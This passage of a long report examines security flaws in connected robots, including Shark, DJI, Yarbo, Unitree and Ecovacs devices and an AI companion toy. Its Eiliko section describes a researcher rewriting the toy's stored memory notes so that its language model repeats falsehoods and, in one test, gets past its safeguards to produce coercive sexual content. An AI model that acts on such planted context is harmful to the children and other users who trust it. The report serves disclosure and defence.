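The official app probably helped to hide the fault. DJI's programmers would have written it to request data only from the owner's robot, so it would have worked the same whether or not the broker checked ownership. DJI could have tested the Romo with this app for years without noticing the fault. Azdoufal's home-made program exposed it because it happened to request data from more than his own robot.

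Stopping customers from writing such programs would have hidden the fault for longer without removing it, because every Romo owner already had a token that worked on all the others. DJI's account suggests that other people had found the fault too. In a letter that TechSpot describes, the company said that few people had used it and that nearly all of them were security researchers, which implies that at least one was not.

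Hobbyists still have some reason to be cautious, because someone who lets an AI assistant write a program may not know exactly what the program requests. A server with proper checks rejects a request that is too broad, but DJI's broker accepted it and gave the customer access to other people's robots before he knew anything was wrong. A hobbyist is more likely to receive other robots' messages by accident than to drive the robots, because an MQTT client can subscribe to thousands of channels at once but has to send a command to one particular channel.

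AI coding tools will probably make such encounters more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, argues that they make it much easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit software flaws. Popular Science raises the same concern. Azdoufal is not the best example, because he is a software engineer who runs AI at a holiday-home management company and might have managed without help. The AI assistant also did not have to break any defence, because the broker sent the data.

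The assistant did the tedious part, studying the traffic between a vacuum and its maker's server until the format of the messages became clear. That work used to keep most people out, so a server with no access list could go unnoticed for years because few owners would get far enough to find the flaw. A hobbyist can now get that far just to use a game controller, and a stalker could use the same method.

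### Shark: one vacuum's certificate

Shark made the same design error, but exploiting it took more work and gave an attacker more control. A researcher known as tokay0 bought a Shark vacuum, took it apart and extracted its device certificate, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026). A device certificate is a digital credential that identifies the robot when it connects to Shark's cloud, which runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS).

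Malwarebytes compares the arrangement to each vacuum having a private inbox in the cloud, where its commands arrive. SharkNinja's rules were so broad that anyone with a certificate from one vacuum could also put commands in the inboxes of others in the same AWS region, a geographical group of Amazon data centres.

Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester at the security company Finite State, called this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" in Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*. The certificate correctly identified the vacuum that was connecting, but the cloud then let that vacuum control others. The newsletter it4sec, in *Hack one Shark vacuum & control millions of them*, also blames hardcoded credentials, which makes the case sound like UniPwn, where every robot had the same key. By Shuttleworth's account, however, SharkNinja had given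 each device its own certificate. With narrower permissions, someone who dismantled a vacuum would have gained control of only that vacuum.

The inboxes also accepted a type of message that made the vacuum run system commands, which made Shark's flaw worse than the Romo's. On the Romo, Azdoufal could do roughly what DJI's app could, and could also receive the data that the robots sent. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) reports that the Shark commands ran with root access, so an attacker could reach every layer of the robot's software. On tokay0's own machines, this made it possible to drive the vacuum, read the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password, which was kept in plain text, and view the live camera on models that have one.

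Shuttleworth lists several weaknesses in the chain: poor protection of the vacuum's startup and debugging functions, the broad cloud permissions, and the dangerous command feature. He notes that each might have looked minor to someone who tested it alone. For example, a weakness that requires someone to open up their own vacuum does not seem to threaten large numbers of other owners.

SharkNinja acknowledged the report in March 2026 but still had no fix when tokay0 published on 13 July, leaving out the attack code. (Malwarebytes wrote that SharkNinja had known for more than six months, which does not fit a report in March.) By 20 July the company had patched the flaw on its cloud servers, so owners had nothing to install. SharkNinja may have had reasons to be careful, since a mistake in the permissions could have cut off a very large number of working vacuums. Even so, it is hard to believe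 that a fix which arrived a week after publication needed more than four months.

SharkNinja says it has "completely addressed the identified vulnerability", and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that tokay0 also records it as patched. But narrower cloud permissions do not by themselves change what is stored on the vacuum, which may still include the Wi-Fi password in readable form. It is therefore safer to erase a Shark before selling it or throwing it away.

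### What the count of 674,000 means

Many reports on the Shark flaw gave a figure of about 674,000 vacuums, which comes from 24 hours of traffic that tokay0 watched in one AWS region. According to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution*, the traffic included more than 10.5 million messages from 1,517,605 different serial numbers. For 673,816 of those serial numbers, or about 44%, it included a reply that tokay0 associated with the command feature.

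So the figure of 674,000 is an estimate of how many vacuums had the feature an attacker would use, not a count of vacuums that anyone hacked or that tokay0 tried the attack on. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) stresses that tokay0 observed the devices communicating with the cloud and did not test them individually. Rogerson writes that they responded to "a command probe", which would mean that somebody had sent them a message. The other accounts, including CyberInsider's statement that tokay0 tried the attack only on machines tokay0 owned, make Vacuum Wars' account more likely.

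The true number of vulnerable vacuums could be higher, as tokay0 thinks it is, because the count leaves out other regions and any vacuum that was offline that day. It could also be lower, because a vacuum with the command feature might still have refused a stranger's command for some other reason. Only trying a command on each vacuum would have shown that.

The figure is also not a count of the vacuums whose certificates an attacker could have used. CyberInsider reports that an older Shark with older firmware had stricter permissions, so SharkNinja may have introduced the mistake later, in how it set up new devices. Nobody outside the company knows how many certificates had overly broad permissions, and tokay0 called that number even harder to estimate. It makes little difference to owners, because an attacker needed only one such certificate.

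CyberInsider adds that an attacker would have had to know or guess the target's serial number. This was a weak obstacle, because anyone with the certificate needed to send commands could also use it to listen, and tokay0 had seen a million and a half serial numbers that way in one day. Finding a particular person's vacuum would have been harder than picking one at random.

There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw, but that is mildly reassuring at best. Their commands would have arrived through SharkNinja's own cloud under a genuine certificate, so an owner would have had no obvious way to detect them. SharkNinja could check much more easily than owners could, if it kept records of which certificate was used to send each command.

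### Eiliko: rewriting what a companion says

Azdoufal's next discovery was about the Eiliko, an Energize Lab toy robot that does little except talk. It connects to Wi-Fi and uses a large language model to hold conversations. The company's older, similarly named Eilik, a desk robot from 2022, follows pre-programmed rules, according to Robots in Life's *Eilik*.

Hollister broke the story in The Verge in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from 68,000 robots, apparently the whole active fleet. The service had also used the conversations to build profiles of the people talking, including their names, birthdays, jobs, relationships and personality traits. More than 31,000 of the profiles belonged to children. Another described a 52-year-old woman who "has difficulty trusting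 family members" and felt isolated, information that a con artist could use. Azdoufal searched the database for the word "suicide" and found people asking the toy about death.

To check the claim, a reporter from The Verge bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. When the reporter asked whether it shared what it heard, the toy answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript of the conversation within minutes.

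Azdoufal also remotely altered the memory of the reporter's Eiliko and the way its language model responded. The toy began calling the reporter Martha, spoke of a car accident that had supposedly killed both parents, and said that the Earth is flat. When told that a teacher disagreed, it replied, "Your teacher is wrong". In a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Boero (2026), in *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*, also reports that a researcher remotely altered the toy's personality.

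A language model does not retain information between conversations on its own, so a companion robot stores notes about its owner and gives them to the model as text before it answers. If an attacker changes the notes to include a false name or a false report of a parent's death, the model answers as if they were true. The attacker does not need to speak to the robot or break its software.

The model's training seems to have blocked some of the changes. The altered Eiliko still warned against getting into a stranger's car, and when asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic. But the later test got past whatever had prevented sexual content, so a parent could not have relied on those safeguards.

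Of the five layers, Azdoufal reached the instructions and the information that the model works from. TechSpot does not describe him replacing the Eiliko's firmware or moving its body. On a vacuum, the access he gained would be less alarming than control of the firmware or movement. But a companion robot mostly talks, and a small child who trusts it has no way of knowing that somebody else is choosing its words.

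*Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) reports a similar weakness in another AI toy, though Thacker describes only reading data. He and a colleague could log in to the toy's administration panel with their ordinary Google accounts. The login confirmed who they were, and the panel let them in even though they had no connection to the toy or the children. They found transcripts from tens of thousands of sessions, along with children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes. The panel also held the earlier conversations that the toy's model used as context, the same kind of material that Azdoufal rewrote on the Eiliko.

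TechSpot reported on 17 October that Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure. DJI and SharkNinja, by contrast, said they had fixed their flaws, and outsiders could compare those statements with what they saw.

### From one robot to a whole fleet

All three cases became known by the size of the fleet, but the researchers showed control of only a few robots.

| | Robots in the headline figure | Why those robots were in it | Robots that someone demonstrably controlled | What they changed |
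|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | About 7,000 | Their messages reached Azdoufal's program | A test with a friend, by Azdoufal's account | Movement; he also used the camera |
| Shark | About 674,000 | They gave a reply linked to the command feature | A second vacuum that tokay0 owned | Any software on it, through system commands |
| Eiliko | About 68,000 | Azdoufal could reach their conversations | The reporter's toy | Memory and spoken answers |

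Testing a single robot is the responsible approach, since testing the whole fleet would mean breaking into robots in thousands of homes. It is unclear how far the results from one robot apply to the others.

A missing ownership check found with one robot usually affects many others. Software may differ between robots, but a server applies the same rule to all of them, so if it let a stranger command one Romo, it would probably have let them command the rest. This inference is less certain for Shark, where more than half of the vacuums showed no sign of the command feature. Azdoufal says an attacker could have changed every Eilik at the same time. This is plausible because he had already read data from what looked like the entire fleet, but he altered only the reporter's Eilik.

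If he is right, an attacker would not need a worm, because a server that accepts commands from the wrong person can pass them to all its robots within minutes, wherever they are. UniPwn could only have spread between robots within Bluetooth range.

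## Yarbo's yard robots: the maker's own maintenance access

Yarbo, like DJI, SharkNinja and Energize Lab, had left out a check on its servers. It had also deliberately built a way for its staff to log in to every customer's robot, and strangers could use it too. Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, published the details on 7 May 2026.

Yarbo started in 2015 as a robot snowblower company. It now sells a "core" robot on tank treads that pushes or pulls attachments for mowing, trimming, edging, and clearing leaves or snow. The mower costs about $5,000 and weighs roughly 200 pounds (90 kilograms). It has two cutting discs with five blades each, according to Kaspersky's *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026). Yarbo lists its headquarters as New York, but Yarbo is another name for Hanyang Tech, a company in Shenzhen, China.

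### A mower driven from Germany

Sean Hollister, the journalist who covered the Romo and the Eiliko, lay down on the ground behind a Yarbo while Makris drove it at him from Germany, nearly 6,000 miles away. The robot belonged to Matt Petach, a retired network architect, who had agreed to the test and watched by video from another part of California. Makris took control of it while it was idle and again in the middle of mowing. In Hollister (2026), *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, the robot climbs onto the author's chest and pins him down before Makris backs it off. (Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) puts Makris under his own mower, which is wrong on both counts.)

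The blades were not spinning, and the robot was in reverse so that its treads would reach Hollister first. The test showed that a stranger on another continent could drive the machine onto a person, but not that he could do so with the blades spinning. Makris says he could have started them, which is easy to believe because Yarbo's software starts them for every mowing job.

In the test, nothing stopped the robot from reversing onto a man. Kaspersky concludes that the robot has no hardwired protection against hitting things, but one test can't show that, because the robot might have sensors that only work when it moves forward or steers itself.

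Makris could also see owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact GPS positions. Hollister checked this by driving to a house in Silicon Valley, where he saw a Yarbo in the yard where it appeared on Makris's map. The owner, Wayne Yu, confirmed that the Wi-Fi passwords were his. The evidence is therefore better than for the Romo, which Hollister never saw anyone drive remotely.

Some addresses could interest people besides burglars. Makris found 12 Yarbos within three kilometres of a major power plant, and one of them seemed to belong to a nuclear security analyst.

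### How three faults combined

Every Yarbo ran an undocumented login service that gave root access to anyone who logged in, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026). Yarbo's technicians reached it from the internet through a tunnel, a connection that the robot opened to a company server and kept open. App commands travel in a similar way, but this tunnel led to the robot's login instead of a fixed list of commands.

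The root password was the same on every robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7414* (2026) describes it as embedded in the firmware. Kaspersky notes that the password was not very strong, but its strength hardly mattered because anyone with a copy of the firmware could read it.

The robot also contained its own message broker, which accepted anonymous connections and had no rules about who could read or send what. Any device on the same network could therefore read the robot's data or give it commands, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-7415 Detail* (2026).

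The official severity scores understate how dangerous the first two faults were together. AHA! gives the maintenance login 7.2 out of 10, partly because an attacker needed a valid username and password to use it, but the shared password gave every attacker a valid login. INCIBE lists the shared password at 9.8.

AHA! adds that the open broker would let an attacker find particular robots. This doesn't quite fit NVD's description, since a broker inside one robot, open to one home network, can only reveal that robot. Makris's map of robots around the world must have come from Yarbo's cloud, which had its own broker with a similar fault that became public in June.

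Yarbo's robots were therefore open to two kinds of remote attack. An attacker could use the cloud broker to send a robot commands it already accepted, such as driving instructions. An attacker with root access, which the maintenance login gave, could also explore the home network or add the robot to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers used to attack other targets. The difference between these attacks probably explains why TechSpot reports that Makris needed only a robot's serial number, while Kaspersky says he needed the serial number and the root password. Needing the serial number would not have slowed him down much, because the numbers follow a predictable pattern.

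### Why owners could not shut it out

Owners who found out about the maintenance login had no setting to turn it off. AHA! found that it survived a factory reset and ordinary firmware updates, and that the robot routinely restored it at startup. INCIBE states that owners could not change the password. Makris says they could, but that the next update changed it back.

Malwarebytes ended its article on Yarbo with the usual advice to change default passwords and install updates, but on this robot installing an update would have undone the password change.

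Yarbo said the robot monitored certain files and restored them if they disappeared, to protect it from accidental deletion or damage. That is a sensible feature for a machine that is hard to bring in for repair. Yarbo says the feature had nothing to do with keeping the login in place, which may well be true, but it made the login harder to remove.

AHA! suggested blocking the login service at the router, putting the robot on a separate network and watching for unexpected outgoing connections. Blocking incoming traffic would probably not have closed the tunnel, because the robot opened it from the inside. A separate network did not protect the robot itself either, since Makris drove Petach's Yarbo while it was on an isolated guest network.

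The remaining option was to disconnect the robot from the internet. Yarbo told owners on 8 May that they could do this without losing their warranty, but they would have to reconnect it to receive the security update.

### The emergency stop

The Yarbo has a big red emergency stop button. According to Makris, an attacker could send a command to unlock the robot after someone had pressed the button.

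An emergency stop can be hard-wired, meaning that pressing the button breaks the circuit that powers the motors. The circuit stays broken until someone resets the button by hand. Until then, an attacker with root access can't run the motors by sending them commands.

In a software stop, the button only signals the robot's computer, which then halts the motors and blocks further movement. Anyone who controls the computer can remove that block. On some machines, the button cuts the power through a switch that the computer can close again, so it protects against a hijacker no better than a software stop.

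Yarbo very probably used a stop button that software could override. Hollister writes that the robot's built-in commands could override its safety features, so Makris apparently did not have to write new software. However, TechSpot, Malwarebytes and Kaspersky all seem to rely on Makris for the claim about the button, and Hollister does not describe a test in which someone pressed it and Makris then moved the robot. Yarbo called Makris's "core technical findings" accurate but did not mention the button.

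Kaspersky writes that an attacker with root access could override the stop. But Hollister's account suggests that a built-in command was enough, in which case someone who could only send commands through the cloud broker might also have been able to release it.

A maker could have an innocent reason for letting owners release the emergency stop from a phone, since it would save them a walk to the robot after a false alarm. A Yarbo can look after a lawn of up to 25,000 square metres, and Yu told Hollister that just walking down to his robot hurt his legs. But a person who presses the stop may have a foot under the machine, and someone indoors with a phone may not know that.

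Yarbo's security notices from May and June do not mention the emergency stop. They describe restrictions on who can send commands, which should keep strangers from releasing the stop. But if the release command still exists, a thief who gets into the owner's account or a relative with permission to operate the robot might be able to use it. No one could release a hard-wired stop by sending a command.

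### Yarbo's case for remote access

Makris first wrote to Yarbo on 12 April. He could not find a security contact, so he dealt with customer support. They assured him that "your Yarbo remains completely secure and under your exclusive control" and described remote access as a safe feature that Yarbo's engineers used only to diagnose customers' problems. According to Kaspersky, support also claimed that the connection was not permanently enabled and that outsiders could not use it.

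Makris published less than four weeks later, without waiting for a fix. Researchers usually avoid this, and the flaw he made public affected thousands of machines with blades. He argued that Yarbo had built the access on purpose, and that companies like it would not change unless someone shamed them publicly.

The results mostly support Makris's decision. Yarbo had disabled the tunnels by the next day, which suggests it could have done so in April. But Makris could not have known Yarbo would act so fast, and his decision would look much worse if it had taken a month.

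Yarbo's co-founder, Kenneth Kohlmann, signed the company's statement of 8 May. He apologised, thanked Makris and accepted responsibility for the products and for the company's first response. Malwarebytes called the statement unusually detailed and refreshingly blunt, which seems fair. Its weakest part is the repeated use of "historical" and "legacy", which could lead owners of newer robots to think the problem did not affect them, although AHA! found the login in firmware from April 2026.

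Kohlmann said Yarbo would limit remote access to authorised staff, ask the owner's permission before each use and gradually start keeping records, but did not offer to remove the access at this point. In *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower*, Hollister (2026) pointed out that Yarbo had already claimed that only authorised employees could get in, and asked why customers could not decide whether to have the tunnel at all.

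Yarbo's spokespeople replied the next day that without the maintenance access, the company would be slower to fix customers' safety, connection and service problems, especially when nobody could easily inspect the robot in person.

The argument for remote access has some merit. A 90-kilogram robot is expensive to ship, and the nearest technician may be hours away. An engineer who can log in can look at a fault while it is happening, and may find a dangerous one before the owner uses the robot again. Some customers were clearly worried about losing this help. In the replies to Yarbo's forum post of the statement, one owner asked whether the changes would slow down open support requests. Another, who had installed a Yarbo at a college, said part of the system kept losing its network connection. Support had called this a known issue, but it was still unresolved a year later, so the company's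 remote access had not been enough to solve every connection problem.

But the argument only justifies a login that works while an owner wants help. It does not justify keeping one open on thousands of robots that had nothing wrong with them, hiding it from owners, or using one password for all of them. Permanent access would be most useful when a robot's software is too broken for the owner to approve a session in the app. Even then, the robot would need a working internet connection, so such cases are probably a small share of repairs.

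On 11 May Kohlmann went further and promised that future robots would have no remote backdoor unless their owners chose to have one (Hollister, 2026, *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*). An owner with a problem would first send Yarbo a log file. If that was not enough, they could run a script that installed a temporary, single-use tunnel. The script would be on every robot but do nothing until the owner ran it. Malwarebytes criticised Yarbo that same day for not letting owners opt out, the policy Kohlmann was promising to change.

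Owners may have trouble checking that Yarbo has kept this promise. The company also said it would give every robot its own root password and would not share those passwords with owners. This is the right way to keep strangers out, but it stops owners from looking inside their robots to see whether the tunnel is gone. When Hollister raised the problem, Kohlmann told him Yarbo was in touch with Makris, who might be able to check the changes.

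### The fixes, and a CVE that came after them

In an update online by 18 May, Yarbo reported that it had retired the old root password, revoked the shared tunnel credentials and removed the fixed credentials from its phone app. In a second update, online by 10 June, Yarbo announced that owners could now send commands only to robots they owned or had permission to use. Each robot also received its own certificate for connecting to the cloud.

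On 11 June the American cybersecurity agency CISA published two more flaws, which Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec had reported. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the app contained credentials for Yarbo's cloud broker that were the same for all users. Anyone who extracted them could read data from the whole fleet and send commands to any robot. This flaw, CVE-2026-10557, has a severity score of 9.8. The other, CVE-2026-7368, was that the cloud did not check who owned a robot, so a customer's own credentials worked on everyone else's robots, as they had at DJI.

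CVE-2026-10557 was a late public record of a fault that Yarbo had already dealt with, not a new fault that appeared after its earlier fixes.

| Fault | What it allowed | What Yarbo announced |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance login (CVE-2026-7413) | Root access over the internet, for anyone with the password | Tunnels off by 8 May; shared tunnel credentials revoked by 18 May |
| Shared root password (CVE-2026-7414) | The same password worked on every robot | Passwords reset by 8 May; updates for separate passwords had reached 1,000 robots by 11 May |
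| Open broker inside the robot (CVE-2026-7415) | Commands from any device on the same network | Nothing that clearly covers it |
| Shared broker credentials in the app (CVE-2026-10557) | Commands to any robot over the internet | Removed from the app by 18 May |
| No ownership check in the cloud (CVE-2026-7368) | The same, using any customer's credentials | Check in place by 10 June |

CISA warned that removing the shared credentials from the app would not be enough, because any single credential could still give access to the whole fleet until the cloud checked ownership. Yarbo removed the credentials first, so for up to a few weeks before it added the ownership check, a customer may still have been able to command a stranger's mower. CISA had no reports that anyone had exploited either flaw.

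It is also unclear when every robot got its own root password. On 11 May, Kohlmann expected this "soon", but a week later Yarbo was still working to replace "any remaining shared-credential models". The June update covers the credentials robots use to connect to the cloud, not the root password.

The most obvious gap is the broker inside the robot. Yarbo's June changes apply to messages between the robot and the cloud, but NVD describes a fault that someone on the home network could exploit without using the cloud. Yarbo may have fixed it without announcing it. Until that is clear, a separate network for the robot is still a good idea because it keeps other devices in the house from reaching the broker.

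Owners should have at least firmware 3.13.11 and app version 3.18.6, the versions in Yarbo's June update. CISA says an earlier app version, 3.17.4, fixes the two flaws it lists. On 2 July, Kaspersky still considered it unclear whether Yarbo had fixed everything.

### 6,000, 11,000 or 50,000 robots

Reports on the size of Yarbo's fleet differ by a factor of eight. The best-supported figure is about 11,000, the number of robots Makris was tracking worldwide when Hollister interviewed him. TechSpot gives the same total, with roughly 5,000 in the United States.

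Kaspersky writes that Makris was tracking 6,000 mowers when he published. It doesn't explain the number, which may be an earlier count or cover only some regions. Makris's map of the United States and Europe showed a similar number of robots, around 5,400.

There is no good reason to use the fleet size of more than 50,000. It comes from the headline of *Yarbo Robot Fleet CVE-2026-10557* (2026), an article by the security company ZeroPath, which labels it as entirely AI-generated and warns that it may contain errors. CISA, whose advisory the article is about, gives no fleet size.

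The true total could still be somewhat above 11,000, because no one can track a robot through Yarbo's servers until it connects to them, and people who bought one only to clear snow may not have had it switched on in spring.

Makris showed Hollister that he could control two of these robots, Petach's and one in upstate New York, which he interrupted while it was mowing. All the robots had the same password and cloud rules, so he could very likely have done the same to most of the others that were online.

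### The same kind of tunnel in Unitree's Go1

Makris and Finisterre had earlier exposed a backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog that used a similar tunnel. Unitree had installed CloudSail, a remote access service made by another Chinese company, Zhexi. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reported that the service started when the dog detected an internet connection. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* notes that Unitree did not document the tunnel or ask owners whether they wanted it.

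Anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where the dogs were and watch live video from those that were online, without logging in, according to Axios. Taking full control also required a password, but the Go1 came with a well-known default. Changing it risked breaking part of the robot because some of the robot's own scripts relied on it, as heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* explains. On Yarbo's robots, by contrast, the next update undid any password change.

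The Go1's owners were better off in one respect, because they could switch the tunnel service off, and AHA! recommended doing so.

AHA! credits Unitree with cancelling the key to the tunnels two days after receiving the report. heise online calls the response very late, because a researcher had pointed out the problem on X in December 2023, more than a year before Unitree cancelled the key. Both accounts can be right if Unitree ignored the post and acted only on the formal report. Cancelling that one key cut off remote control through the tunnels for every Go1 at once, and Yarbo later did much the same by disabling its own tunnels. A maker that can reach its whole fleet through one server can usually close that route just as quickly once it decides to.

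## The Ecovacs vacuum hijackings of 2024

Azdoufal, tokay0 and Makris all reported the flaws they found. In 2024, however, strangers took over Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several American homes and used them to frighten and insult the residents. Ecovacs, a company in Suzhou, China, made the vacuums.

### Three homes in six days

Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television on 24 May 2024 when his vacuum started making a noise like a broken-up radio signal. In the Ecovacs app he saw that a stranger was using the live camera and the remote control. He assumed it was a glitch, reset his password, restarted the vacuum and sat down again with his wife and their 13-year-old son. Almost immediately the vacuum moved again, and this time a voice from its speaker clearly and repeatedly shouted racist obscenities. Swenson turned it off, took it to the garage and never switched it on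 again.

On the same day in Los Angeles, someone made an X2 chase its owner's dog while making abusive comments through the speaker. Five days later, late at night, a man in El Paso, Texas, heard racial slurs coming from his X2 and unplugged it.

All three accounts come from *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024), by Australia's ABC News. The Minnesota case has the best evidence. Swenson had no video, but Ecovacs investigated and told him by email that an "unauthorised person" had acquired his account and password. The other two cases rest on the owners' reports.

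PC Gamer describes Swenson's case as one of many that ABC catalogued, but ABC gives details of only three and says that nobody knows how many vacuums the attackers reached. The true number could easily be higher, because owners noticed the intruders only when they made a noise.

Little is known about the attackers either. Ecovacs said it had found the culprit's IP address and blocked it, but an IP address identifies only an internet connection, and an intruder can usually get another one. Swenson thought the voice might be a teenager's. The timing, the shared model and the similar abuse suggest one person or group, though several people could have been using the same method. ABC mentions no demand for money, so the most likely motive is amusement.

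### A PIN that only the app checked

Using the X2's camera or driving it remotely was supposed to require a four-digit PIN as well as an Ecovacs account login. But only the phone app checked the PIN. Neither Ecovacs's server nor the vacuum did, as Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) notes.

To an owner using the official app, the PIN appeared to protect the video. The app asked for the PIN, compared it with the correct one and requested the video only if they matched. The server sent the video without checking whether anyone had entered a PIN.

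Because the Ecovacs app runs on the attacker's own phone or computer, the attacker can change it to skip the check or replace it with a program that sends the request directly, much as Azdoufal replaced DJI's app. Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-52327* (2025) defines this type of weakness as one that a modified app can exploit by leaving out the check.

The attacker did not need to guess the PIN, so a twelve-digit PIN would have been no safer. Encrypting the connection would not have helped either, just as it did not help at DJI. The PIN could only stop someone using the official app, such as a child with a parent's unlocked phone.

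To make the PIN work, Ecovacs had to move the check to a computer that the attacker does not control. If the server sends video only after receiving the right PIN, an attacker cannot bypass the check by changing the app. The server must also limit wrong guesses, because a program could quickly try all 10,000 combinations. The robot could do the check instead, as Roborock says its vacuums do for video calls.

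CISA's *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025) rates the severity of the PIN flaw at 6.5 out of 10. CISA describes only access to the video, so the score accounts for the loss of privacy but not for an attacker changing anything. ABC reports that the same PIN was also meant to protect the remote control, so the score is probably too low.

Dennis Giese, a researcher who takes apart connected devices, and his colleague Braelynn Luedtke warned Ecovacs about the flaw before making it public at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2023, in a talk called *Sucking dust and cutting grass*. They said the PIN worked on an "honour system". Ecovacs had about five months after the talk to repair the flaw before the attacks, during which anyone who had watched could try to exploit it.

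### Why the attackers probably did not use Bluetooth

Giese and Luedtke presented more flaws in August 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in the United States. The most serious let a stranger take over an Ecovacs robot by Bluetooth. Press coverage often confuses this flaw with the attacks in people's homes. The talk came more than two months after those attacks, so it could not have prompted them, although Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked* suggests it did.

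The Bluetooth flaws closely resemble UniPwn. Ecovacs's robots all encrypted their Bluetooth messages with the same key, and some also ran system commands hidden in those messages. An attacker could combine the two flaws to get root access and then control the robot over the internet. *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners* (Paganini, 2024) gives the attack's range as 450 feet (about 140 metres). Kaspersky gives 50 metres for the vacuums and more than 100 for the mowers, which have stronger Bluetooth.

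Bluetooth is an unlikely explanation, even at the longest of these ranges. The attacks in Minnesota and Los Angeles happened on the same day, more than 2,000 kilometres apart. Someone would have had to go near each house beforehand, at the right moment, because the vacuums switch on Bluetooth only for 20 minutes after starting up and once a day during an automatic restart. ABC also thinks the attackers are unlikely to have used Bluetooth. Swenson saw the intruder's activity in his Ecovacs app, which is consistent with access through his account.

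There was a much simpler explanation than a Bluetooth worm. The researchers said that a hijacked Ecovacs robot could attack others nearby, so a worm could in theory have covered the distance, but only through an unbroken chain of vulnerable robots.

### Reused passwords

Ecovacs told Swenson there was "a high possibility" that his account had been compromised by credential stuffing, in which an attacker takes usernames and passwords stolen from one website and tries them on others. This works when people reuse passwords. The company told ABC it had found no evidence that anyone got into the accounts through a breach of its own systems.

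This account of how the attackers got in is plausible. It explains how they could reach homes in different states, and it fits CISA's finding that only someone who had already logged in could bypass the PIN. But the evidence is thin. The account was described only as "a high possibility", and ABC does not report whether Swenson had reused his password.

Password reuse remains the better guess, though intruders could also have got in with a stolen login token instead of a password. CISA lists a flaw that let someone intercept the app's traffic and steal a token, which Kaspersky says could happen on an insecure network. That would have been hard to do to several households in different states in one week.

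A stolen password alone does not explain the hijackings, because the PIN should have stopped the attackers from watching through the camera or driving the vacuum. Giese and Luedtke had already shown that the PIN could be bypassed. Most likely the attackers entered the account with a reused password and then exploited the PIN flaw to reach the camera and controls. However, no public evidence shows how they got past the PIN, and they could have guessed it or found it some other way.

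Ecovacs's explanation was therefore incomplete in the company's favor, since it covered a possible mistake by the customer but left out the company's own. Swenson says nobody at Ecovacs mentioned the PIN flaw to him. He told ABC that when he asked whether this had happened to other people, they "just act shocked". A senior employee told him three or four times that he should have had a video. Swenson wondered whether the company was trying to discourage him from complaining.

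### What Ecovacs has fixed since

Ecovacs told ABC in October 2024 that it had fixed the PIN flaw, and Giese replied that the fix was insufficient. The company's later actions support him. Ecovacs's *Insufficient PIN Validation for Live Video Feed Access in App* (2024), published on 17 December, announces version 3.0.2 of the app and a change on the server. The server change is the important part, since an attacker can keep using the old app. The change came nearly seven months after the attacks and almost a year after the researchers made the flaw public.

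Ecovacs was also slow to accept the Bluetooth findings. According to Paganini, a spokesperson first told the news site TechCrunch that the company would not fix the flaws, but it reversed this decision some weeks later. Ecovacs's *Bluetooth Remote Code Execution (BLE RCE) Vulnerability in Deebot Product Series* (2024) announced updates for the X2 and several other vacuums on 19 November, and updates for the company's mowers followed at the end of the month.

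Those updates stopped strangers from getting root access over Bluetooth, but in January 2025 CISA still listed no fix for the shared Bluetooth key. Anyone with that key could give commands to nearby robots that used it. The robots' firmware updates used a predictable encryption key, so a robot would accept an altered update from someone who had worked out the key. CISA knew of no fix for that flaw either.

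Ecovacs released more fixes in 2025. Giese, Luedtke and Chris Anderson had found that the docking stations of some Deebots broadcast an insecure Wi-Fi network, which an attacker could use to send forged messages to the station. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* reports that Ecovacs released updates for all affected devices. In November, Ecovacs's *Serial Port and Password Security Vulnerabilities in Deebot X2 OMNI Devices* (2025) announced a patch for the X2 Omni's easily cracked root password, almost two years after the researchers made the problem public.

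In December 2025, Ecovacs announced in its *Product Server-Side Security Update Notification* (2025) that its server had not properly checked who was allowed to use some media-handling functions. The company warned that an intruder could have used this flaw to see camera footage and home maps and to control robots. It had fixed the server, so owners did not need to do anything. The notice does not mention anyone exploiting the flaw. This was another authorisation failure, a year after the company had moved its PIN check to the server.

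In January 2026 Ecovacs fixed a command-injection flaw in the Wi-Fi setup of the Deebot X8 Pro Omni, essentially the same mistake as the one behind UniPwn. In July a Japanese advisory, JVN's *Multiple vulnerabilities in DEEBOT PRO M1, DEEBOT PRO K1VAC and ECOVACS PRO* (2026), listed ten flaws in two other cleaning robots and their app. One let an attacker connect to a robot without authentication and operate it. Hellohas Robotics, which supplies the robots in Japan and reported the flaws, said all the robots had received updates.

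Ecovacs handles reports of security flaws better than it did in 2024. It now has a security centre to receive and assess them, credits researchers, and publishes many of its fixes. A company that does this will also appear to have more flaws than one that doesn't disclose them. But Ecovacs's flaws were basic mistakes, and some were found well after the attacks, which should have led the company to look for them.

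### The harm, and what owners could do

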